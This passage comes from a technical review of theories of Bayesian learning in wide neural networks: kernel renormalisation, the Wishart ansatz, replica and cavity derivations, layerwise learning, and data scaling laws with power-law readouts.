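q = 1 − n/k + (n/k) · s/qᴸ.

If k is much larger than n, this gives q = 1, which recovers the infinite-width theory. For n = k, the total factor rescaling the kernel is qᴸ = s^{L/(L+1)}. If the labels are twice as large as expected (s = 4), this factor is 2 with one hidden layer and 2.8 with three. Without label noise, the factor cancels from the mean prediction and multiplies the variance, so finite width changes how much posterior samples differ from one another but not their average.

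### The equivalent Wishart ansatz

Li and Sompolinsky extended the formula for linear networks to non-linear ones by putting in the ReLU kernel, which worked surprisingly well for about 100 samples and fewer than five layers. Rosalba Pacelli and colleagues (2023) then treated general activations with one hidden layer, using an informal argument that certain sums over the training set are Gaussian. Baglioni and colleagues, who include Pacelli, say that neither work gave a convincing reason why the same reduction should hold for deeper non-linear networks.

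Their own proposal, the equivalent Wishart ansatz, treats the kernel of a non-linear layer as if it followed a Wishart distribution with the correct average Θ(K). The kernel doesn't actually follow this distribution, because the neurons' outputs are not Gaussian. The ansatz also neglects the shifts of order 1/k that arise when one averages the kernel of a fluctuating layer. The formula for S(q) then holds with the non-linear kernel, and for ReLU it reproduces Li and Sompolinsky's guess. The approximation has to give the right distribution of q only along the directions that matter for the posterior, so it need not describe every entry of the kernel correctly.

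Baglioni and colleagues first tested this on untrained networks, using photographs, handwritten digits and Gaussian inputs. They measured how the probability of the total factor q₁q₂ … q_L falls off far from its typical value. The fall-off was clearly asymmetric, as the ansatz predicts, whereas a Gaussian approximation failed in both tails. The remaining discrepancies were small for erf neurons. They were larger for ReLU and grew with depth.

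The main test sampled the posterior of networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten hidden layers. The tasks were telling handwritten zeros from ones, telling cars from planes in small photographs, and learning a linear function of Gaussian inputs. The infinite-width theory's predictions were often far from the sampled errors, and the ansatz accounted for between 95% and 99% of the difference, measured by mean squares. Theories that track the full n × n kernel in every layer can describe more kinds of adaptation, but solving their equations is about as hard as sampling the network itself.

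The ansatz became less accurate when both the depth and the ratio n/k were large. With Gaussian inputs and n/k = 2.5, the gap between the errors and the prediction grew gradually with depth, reaching 5–8% for erf neurons. The ansatz failed more abruptly for ReLU networks of six or more hidden layers trained on cars and planes. The sampler first settled on a plateau that matched the theory, then dropped to a state with lower training and test errors. The drop was more pronounced in larger networks and appeared with four different samplers.

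This plateau resembles the metastable universal solution for quadratically many samples, but here there are far fewer samples relative to the number of weights. With eight hidden layers, k = 200 and n = 500, the network has at least 560 weights per sample, far too many for the data to determine them individually. Another difference is that the equations for S(q) predict only the plateau, whereas Barbier and colleagues' equations have a second solution for the state beyond it.

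Baglioni and colleagues tested whether a single factor per layer is enough to describe a network that adapts its features. They scaled down the output, which forces the hidden layers to adapt strongly. In a network with four hidden layers, the kernel measured in the last layer developed a clear block for each class. The renormalised kernel in the theory had no such blocks, but the theory still predicted the test error well. This has a known explanation for deep linear networks, where rescaling the output kernel is equivalent to adding a term proportional to yyᵀ to the kernels of the hidden layers. The output theory is thus compatible with feature learning, but one cannot tell from K_R which features the network has learned.

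Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image. Their order parameters are matrices that reweight pairs of positions, so finite width changes the mean prediction as well as the variance.

### A given data set or a random teacher

Kernel renormalisation can handle arbitrary data because its formulas use X and y directly instead of averaging over them, so it needs no model of how the data were generated. However, it requires an n × n matrix calculation for each data set. The result also describes only one kind of student and doesn't show whether another learner could do better.

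The Bayes-optimal calculation averages over data sets, so it requires their distribution. A random teacher provides this distribution and also allows the use of the Nishimori identity. The benefits are that the equations no longer contain the n × n matrices, the error is a lower bound for every learner, and the overlaps show which parts of the teacher the student has recovered.

| Theory | Data | Sizes | Unknowns to solve for | What adapts to the labels |
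|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite width | any | k far larger than n | none | only the combination of fixed features |
| Kernel renormalisation, one output | any | k in proportion to n | one factor per layer | also the scale of the kernel |
| Bayes-optimal, linear-sample | random teacher | k and n in proportion to d | one overlap | the linear part |
| Bayes-optimal, quadratic-sample | random teacher | k in proportion to d, n to d² | overlaps of neurons and matrices | also the quadratic part and individual neurons |

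The theories should agree if we give kernel renormalisation the labels of a matched random teacher. Write K for Θᴸ(C). Setting the derivative of S(q) to zero at q_l = 1 gives the condition

Tr[K(K + ΔI)⁻¹] = yᵀ(K + ΔI)⁻¹K(K + ΔI)⁻¹y.

For random teachers, the average of yyᵀ at fixed inputs is K + ΔI, up to corrections that vanish with width. Substituting this into the right-hand side makes it equal to the left-hand side, so the solution is q_l = 1 at every width and the kernel needs no rescaling.

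This explains why the widths do not appear in Cui and colleagues' formula but matter for photographs. Labels from a matched teacher already have the size implied by the student's prior, but labels for photographs usually do not. For Gaussian inputs, odd activations and linearly many samples, kernel regression then reduces to the optimal ridge regression of the equivalent linear model.

Numbers from the two literatures are not directly comparable, because Baglioni and colleagues report the error of a single posterior sample, which is twice ε when the teacher is matched and the test labels are noiseless.

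### Where the two sample regimes meet

The linear-sample and quadratic-sample theories rest on different calculations, so their limits provide a check. The linear-sample error as α₁ = n/d goes to infinity must equal the quadratic-sample error as α = n/d² goes to zero, because in both limits the student has learned the linear part completely and nothing else.

With one hidden layer and μ₀ = 0, the linear-sample error levels off at

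ν = E[σ(z)²] − μ₁² = μ₂²/2 + μ₃²/6 + … .

The quadratic-sample error is

ε = (μ₂²/2)(1 + γv̄² − R₂) + g(1) − E_v[v²g(Q(v))].

At small α the student has not specialised, so Q(v) = 0 and the last term vanishes. The conjugate parameter R̂₂ = αμ₂²/(Δ + ε) goes to zero, which makes the observation of S pure noise. Its estimation error is then mmse_S(0) = 1, so R₂ = γv̄². What remains is

ε = μ₂²/2 + g(1),

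and since g(1) = μ₃²/6 + μ₄²/24 + …, this is ν again. For tanh(2z) both limits are 0.103. For shifted ReLU, the linear-sample theory gives 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091, and the quadratic-sample theory gives 0.0796 + 0.0113 = 0.091.

For two hidden layers with tanh(2z) scaled to unit variance, the linear-sample recursion also gives the universal error of the quadratic-sample theory, ν = 0.162 × 0.838 + 0.162 = 0.298.

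At finite size, the formulas overlap instead of joining at a point. For shifted ReLU with d = 200, Δ = 0.1, mean-zero readouts and n = 4,000 (so α₁ = 20 and α = 0.1), the linear-sample formula gives an error of 0.100 because it counts the whole quadratic part as noise. The quadratic-sample formula gives 0.085 in the wide-layer approximation because it assumes the student knows the linear part perfectly. Solving for both parts together gives 0.094.

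For small α, the quadratic part reduces the error by about α(μ₂⁴/2)/(ν + Δ), while the unlearned linear part adds (ν + Δ)/α₁. In this example the two corrections are equal in size at n ≈ 1.7d^{3/2}, or about 4,800 samples. The linear-sample formula is more accurate well below that number, and the quadratic-sample formula is more accurate well above it.

### Yoshino's theory of learning from both ends

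A different replica theory predicts that the middle of a deep network learns last. Yoshino (2020), in *From complex to simple*, studied networks of L layers that all have the same width N, including the input and the output. Every neuron outputs the sign of a weighted sum, and the student must reproduce all N outputs of the teacher exactly for αN training inputs. (In this theory, α is the number of samples divided by N.)

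The number of samples is only proportional to the input dimension, but each sample supplies N labels. With N = 200, L = 20 and α = 25, for example, 5,000 samples supply a million output signs, and the network has 800,000 weights. In terms of labels per weight, the problem is therefore closer to the quadratic-sample regime than to the linear-sample one.

The calculation treats the states of the hidden neurons on the training inputs as unknowns alongside the weights. This turns one complicated function from input to output into a chain of simple constraints between neighbouring layers. Each layer l has two order parameters:

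Q(l) = the overlap between the weights of teacher and student in layer l,

q(l) = the overlap between their neuron states in layer l on the training inputs.

Because teacher and student share the training inputs and outputs, q = 1 at both ends of the network. With few samples, both overlaps are zero in between. As α increases, the layers next to the input and output acquire non-zero overlaps first, followed by those further inside. The thickness of the learned region grows only like ln α, so each additional layer requires several times as much data. In a related calculation with random labels, where the overlaps compare two students, the threshold rose about 2.8-fold per layer. If the network is deep enough, its central layers remain unrelated to the teacher's.

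These transitions are continuous, unlike the abrupt one that Barbier and colleagues find with equal readouts. The unlearned state becomes unstable at a continuous transition, so an algorithm should not get trapped in it.

The 2020 calculation neglects closed loops of connections between layers. A fully connected network has too many loops to ignore, and Yoshino (2023), in *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine*, calls the approximation uncontrolled. The later paper changes the architecture to make the approximation valid. Each neuron receives c randomly chosen inputs from the previous layer, with c large but much smaller than N. The chance that a given short path closes into a loop is about c/N, which vanishes in this limit. The student is also given the wiring, so the hidden neurons are no longer interchangeable. According to Yoshino, the replica solution is exact in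 this setting. The main results of the 2020 calculation still hold.

Yoshino agrees with Barbier and colleagues that the layer next to the input is among the first to learn and that deeper layers need more data, but they disagree about the output end. Yoshino predicts that a network can learn at both ends while its centre remains unlearned. Barbier and colleagues never find this pattern, because the layers in their theory specialise in order when there are two hidden layers and all together in deeper networks.

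The number of outputs probably explains much of the difference. In Yoshino's network, every neuron of the final layer has its own label on every sample, which directly constrains its incoming weights, whereas the neurons of the last hidden layer in Barbier and colleagues' network affect the label only through one weighted sum. The 2020 theory is also poor evidence for any difference between the input and output ends, because neglecting loops makes its equations symmetric between them.

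The theories also differ on how depth affects the error. Yoshino (2023) finds that the test error no longer depends on depth once an unlearned centre has formed. For a teacher with one output, Cui and colleagues' classification formula shows that the error can grow with depth. If all hidden neurons are sign functions and the student has learned the linear part perfectly, it still misclassifies 21% of inputs with one hidden layer, 33% with three and 47% with ten, compared with 50% for guessing. The two results are compatible because Yoshino's student is trained on N outputs that share the same hidden layers, but they show that depth-independence can't be assumed in other settings.

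In Yoshino's picture, it is also unclear how the student and teacher could agree on a new input if their central layers are unrelated. The 2020 paper suggests that small overlaps remain in the centre of finite networks and link the two learned regions, although they vanish in the infinite-size limit. In the 2023 paper's Monte Carlo simulations, overlaps were higher near both ends and weaker, but still present, in between. The test error became independent of depth in deep networks, as predicted, and it fell considerably when the network was narrower. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on effects that the limiting equations leave out.

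Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, looked for the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits. They simulated the weights and neuron states of ten-layer networks as particles at a very low temperature, using 2,000 training images. The trained networks reached test accuracies of up to about 98%. With ten neurons per layer, layers 3 to 5 quickly lost correlation with their earlier states, while the layers on either side changed much more slowly. The thickness of the slow regions was consistent with logarithmic growth in α.

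The digit data don't come from a teacher network, so Huang and colleagues measured overlaps between copies of the student that started from the same partly trained state. A high overlap can mean either that the data constrain a layer or that the layer moves slowly. The outer layers had not reached equilibrium by the end of the runs. The layers also had only ten neurons, which is far from the limit in which Yoshino's equations hold. The experiment supports the idea that the middle layers of such a network are less constrained than the outer ones, but it doesn't test the predicted overlaps with a teacher.

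## A derivation without replicas, and how fast the error falls

Nguyen and Barbier derive the equations for one hidden layer and μ₂ = 0 by the cavity method. They work out what the student can learn about one neuron if all the others act as noise. The method gives a separate overlap for every neuron, so it also covers teachers in which a few neurons matter much more than the rest. For such teachers, it predicts how fast the error falls as n grows.

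Nguyen and Barbier scale the readouts so that their squares add up to 1, which absorbs the factor 1/√k. Equal readouts are then all 1/√k. They also drop the linear part of the activation, because the student learns it almost perfectly when n is much larger than d. This leaves only the cubic and higher parts, which the function g(q) from the replica theory describes.

### Removing one neuron, then one weight

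Single out neuron i and write each label as

y = v_i σ(w_i·x/√d) + R_i(x) + √Δ z,

where R_i is the contribution of all the other neurons. The student can subtract its best estimate of R_i. The error of that estimate has variance close to ε, because leaving out one neuron makes little difference. Nguyen and Barbier assume that this error is Gaussian and independent from one sample to the next, just like the label noise. Dividing by v_i then leaves a single neuron observed with noise of variance (Δ + ε)/v_i².

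This noise can be very strong. In the earlier erf(2z) example with Δ = 0.1, ε is 0.131 before specialisation. With 100 equal readouts, the noise variance is 23, while the non-linear part of the neuron's output has variance 0.131. The student needs hundreds of samples per weight to detect such a weak signal.

The next step singles out one weight of this neuron. A single weight changes the neuron's weighted sum only slightly, so its effect on the output is proportional to the slope σ′. Each sample therefore provides a faint Gaussian observation of the weight. Together, the n samples have signal strength snr_i·g′(q_i), where

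snr_i = (n/d) v_i² / (Δ + ε).

The factor g′(q_i) appears because the student has to estimate the slope from its imperfect knowledge of the neuron. For a Gaussian weight observed at signal strength r, the overlap is r/(1 + r), which gives

q_i/(1 − q_i) = snr_i · g′(q_i).

For equal readouts, this is exactly the saddle-point equation from the replica calculation.

The equation can have several solutions at the same snr_i. To choose between them, Nguyen and Barbier integrate the difference between its two sides and take the maximum of the result. The complete system is then

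q_i = the value of q in [0, 1) that maximises snr_i g(q) + q + ln(1 − q),

ε = Σ_i v_i² [g(1) − g(q_i)].

The integration is not a proof, because rearranging the equation first would give a different function. But the function obtained without rearranging also follows from the proven single-layer formula in the limit of many samples and strong noise, though this limit is slightly outside the range the theorem covers.

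### Two assumptions about the overlaps

The argument requires the overlaps between student and teacher neurons with different indices to have a mean square of order 1/d. It also requires the overlap between student neuron i and teacher neuron i to vary around q_i with a variance of order 1/d.

Nguyen and Barbier prove only the bound on differently numbered neurons, and only for equal readouts.

If neurons with different indices have such small overlaps, the contribution of their cubic and higher terms to the error becomes negligible as the network grows. The method requires μ₂ = 0 because their quadratic terms would not become negligible.

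Nguyen and Barbier similarly derive the formula for ε from these assumptions for n of order d² and readouts of comparable size, then assume it holds in general. The scaling laws concern very unequal readouts, so they rely on the least supported part of the argument.

### What the agreement with replicas shows

The cavity method never takes the number of replicas to zero or exchanges the order of limits, so its agreement with the replica equations is good evidence that those steps did not introduce an error. The agreement also makes an algebraic mistake less likely, although both authors had worked on the replica calculation too.

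The agreement between the two derivations is little evidence for the assumptions they share. Both assume that the unlearned part of the network can be treated as Gaussian, that overlaps between different neurons can be neglected, and that the remaining overlaps concentrate. If one of these assumptions were false, both methods could give the same wrong answer.

Spin-glass theory offers a precedent for a derivation without replicas. *The cavity method for quantum disordered systems* (2010) recounts how the cavity method reproduced the replica results for the standard mean-field spin glass, using assumptions that turned out to be implicit in the replica ansatz. For a related family of models, *Solving the fully-connected spherical p-spin model with the cavity method* (2020) equates the replica-symmetric ansatz with assuming that replicas are uncorrelated and that local fields (the influence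 of the rest of the system on each variable) are Gaussian.

The cavity equations also do not always determine the answer. For erf(2z) with equal readouts, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, they have both an unspecialised and a specialised solution for α between about 1.49 and 1.83. Nguyen and Barbier choose between such solutions with a potential that they call an educated guess, because they cannot derive it from the cavity argument. With equal readouts, this potential is the replica free entropy up to a constant factor, and it places the transition at α = 1.61. Their explicit formula for the first transition gives α = 1.83, where the unspecialised solution disappears. In this example, the cavity method confirms the equations but not the location of the transition.

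### A threshold for each neuron

A neuron's overlap is zero until snr_i exceeds a threshold Λ, which depends only on the activation:

neuron i is learnable if (n/d)v_i²/(Δ + ε) > Λ, where Λ = min_q [−q − ln(1 − q)]/g(q).

For erf(2z), Λ ≈ 15.8, and the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.77 at the threshold. As n grows, the neurons cross the threshold in order from the strongest readout to the weakest.

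Nguyen and Barbier call the number of learnable neurons the effective width, k_c. The neurons below the threshold act as extra label noise of variance g(1)Σ_{i>k_c} v_i². The student's task is then equivalent to learning a teacher with only k_c neurons and noisier labels.

Each learnable neuron contributes v_i²[g(1) − g(q_i)] to the error. Writing v_i² in terms of snr_i turns this into

(Δ + ε)(d/n) · snr_i[g(1) − g(q_i)].

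The last factor always lies between two positive constants, which are 1 and about 1.4 for erf(2z). A learnable neuron therefore contributes about (Δ + ε)d/n to the error regardless of its readout, because the student has to estimate d weights from n noisy samples. A neuron that is not learnable contributes g(1)v_i². Apart from constant factors, the total is

ε ≈ k_c d/n + Σ_{i>k_c} v_i².

### Power-law readouts

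Suppose the readouts decay as v_i ∝ i^(−β) with β > 1/2. The sum of their squares then converges, so the strongest neurons keep a fixed share of the output however wide the network is.

For a fixed noise level, the weakest learnable neuron satisfies k_c^(−2β) ∝ d/n, which gives

k_c ∝ (n/d)^(1/(2β)).

Learnable neurons contribute k_c d/n ∝ (n/d)^(1/(2β)−1) to the error. The others contribute Σ_{i>k_c} i^(−2β) ∝ k_c^(1−2β), which scales the same way with n/d. The error therefore falls as n^(1/(2β)−1) while the student is still learning more neurons. Once n is well above k^(2β)d, every neuron is learnable and the error falls as kd/n.

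For β = 1, the effective width grows as √(n/d) and the error falls as n^(−1/2), then as 1/n. The change comes when n is of order k²d. Solving the equations for erf(2z) with β = 1, d = 200, k = 100 and Δ = 0.1 gives

| n/(kd) | Samples n | Learnable neurons k_c | Error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 5 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 11 | 0.0095 |
| 16 | 320,000 | 24 | 0.0042 |
| 64 | 1,280,000 | 49 | 0.0017 |
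| 256 | 5,120,000 | 99 | 0.00044 |
| 1,024 | 20,480,000 | 100 | 0.00010 |

At first, four times as much data roughly doubles the number of learnable neurons and slightly more than halves the error. The error then falls faster as the student runs out of new neurons to learn, and in the last rows each step reduces it to about a quarter of its previous value.

The readouts also determine whether the error vanishes as d → ∞ with n = αd². If they are all of comparable size, or if β < 1/2, the error tends to a positive constant. If β > 1/2, it vanishes as d^(1/(2β)−1), which is 1/√d for β = 1. If the readouts decay exponentially, only about ln d neurons are learnable, but the error is of order (ln d)/d because the remaining neurons hardly affect the output.

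Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, had already proved the same exponents in a different setting. Their teacher is a sum of even functions with μ₂ ≠ 0, each depending on a single direction in input space, and the number of directions stays fixed as d grows. The exponents apply to the lowest possible error in recovering the directions, and to the prediction error of a two-layer network trained first on the directions and then on the readouts. Getting the same exponents for narrow and wide teachers, whether or not μ₂ is zero, suggests that they depend mainly on how the readouts decay. This agreement does not test the more detailed predictions for wide networks, such as each neuron's overlap.

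### Sampling from a partly informed start

Nguyen and Barbier tested the predicted overlaps by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with d = 200, k = 100, tanh(2z) neurons and Δ = 0.04. They used power-law readouts with β = 0.3 and 0.7, exponentially decaying readouts, and readouts of comparable size. The measured overlaps agreed with the predictions in each case, as did the error curve for β = 0.3.

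The sampler started with the first k_c student neurons equal to the teacher's and the rest random, where k_c came from the theory. The first k_c neurons could have drifted away from the teacher if the predicted state were unstable, so the agreement tests the overlaps and the error. But the simulations do not test k_c itself. Neurons that start at random may stay unaligned because the data do not determine them, or because the sampler cannot align them in the available time. The simulations also do not show that the posterior concentrates around the predicted state.

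### Training narrower students with ADAM

Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with ADAM on a teacher with d = 200, k = 100, tanh(2z) neurons, β = 1 and Δ = 0.01. The students had between 10 and 100 hidden neurons and learned their own readouts. They trained for 10,000 passes through the data, and each neuron's weight vector was rescaled to a fixed length after every pass.

With two samples per inner weight of the teacher (n = 2kd), a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one of the same width. In general, the error first fell as the student's width k_s increased, roughly as k_s^(1−2β), or 1/k_s for β = 1. This error comes from the teacher neurons that the student is too narrow to represent. Beyond a critical width, the error rose again because the additional neurons fitted noise. A Bayes-optimal student avoids this because averaging over the posterior cancels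 the contribution of neurons that the data do not determine.

When the student's width was set to the theoretical k_c, its error fell at the predicted rates, first as n^(−1/2) and then as 1/n. Experiments with β = 1.2 compared the errors with the corresponding rates, n^(−7/12) and 1/n. One could therefore use the theory to choose a student width without a search, if one knows how the readouts decay.

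At the largest n, the error fell more slowly than 1/n because ADAM failed to learn the roughly 5% of neurons with the weakest readouts. Nguyen and Barbier cannot tell whether this is a fundamental computational limit or a result of their training settings. They conjecture that ADAM follows the same rule as the Bayes-optimal student but with a higher threshold. If the threshold is higher by the same factor for every neuron, the exponents do not change.

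The factor may not always be the same. Defilippis and colleagues proved that the error of approximate message passing can fall with a worse exponent than the optimal one expected from the replica theory. For most even functions with μ₂ = 0 and β = 1, the error falls only as n^(−1/4), because weak directions need disproportionately more data. Their result does not directly cover ADAM or odd activations such as tanh.

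The gap can also widen as the network grows. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, analysed gradient descent that uses each sample only once, with equal readouts and noiseless labels. For tanh activations, they estimate that neurons begin to specialise after about k³/ln k samples, whereas the Bayes-optimal student needs on the order of k². ADAM reuses its data, so it may need fewer samples.

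### Two hidden layers

For two hidden layers, Nguyen and Barbier start from the replica-symmetric free entropy that Barbier and colleagues derived for deep networks and adapt it to unequal readouts instead of repeating the cavity derivation, so these results are not independent evidence for the replica theory. They also require μ₀ = μ₁ = μ₂ = 0, which excludes ordinary tanh.

All first-layer neurons play the same role and share one overlap q₀, while each second-layer neuron has its own overlap q_i. With the activation scaled so that g(1) = 1, the error is

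ε = Σ_i v_i² [1 − g(q_i g(q₀))].

If either layer is unlearned, ε stays at 1, so the student has to learn both together. At small overlap, the entropy loss outweighs the benefit, because the loss per first-layer weight grows like q₀² while the benefit per sample grows at most like q₀⁹. At large overlap, the benefit per sample is limited and the total entropy loss is proportional to k₁d, the number of first-layer weights. The student therefore learns nothing until n is of order k₁d, regardless of the readouts. The first layer and the strongest second-layer neurons then become learnable in a single jump.

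In a network with one hidden layer, a sufficiently strong neuron can be learned from a number of samples proportional to d because it has only d weights, whereas in a network with two, even a single dominant second-layer neuron depends on the whole first layer. The requirement μ₁ = 0 is essential here, because a student of an ordinary tanh network can already learn the linear part when n is proportional to d.

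Well above the jump, the error has three parts:

- The first layer contributes an error of order k₁d/n.
- Each learnable second-layer neuron has k₁ incoming weights and contributes about k₁/n.
- Each remaining second-layer neuron has v_i² below a constant times k₁/n, since it would otherwise be learnable.

The k₂ second-layer neurons together contribute at most order k₁k₂/n. Because k₂ is proportional to d, this is no larger in order than the first layer's contribution. The error therefore falls as k₁d/n for every choice of readouts, and the readouts affect only the constant factor.

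The readouts still determine how many second-layer neurons are learnable. For power-law readouts this number grows as (n/k₁)^(1/(2β)), the same law as for one hidden layer with k₁ in place of d. If β = 1 and both layers are as wide as the input, about √d second-layer neurons become learnable at the first jump, when n is of order d². Learning all d second-layer neurons takes on the order of d³ samples.

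Nguyen and Barbier compared the predicted error with that from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for d = k₁ = k₂ = 100, β = 1, Δ = 0.1 and the activation tanh(2z) without its linear part. The two agreed over six runs. The sampler again started with the whole first layer and the top k_c second-layer neurons set to the teacher's values, so the simulations do not test where the jump occurs.
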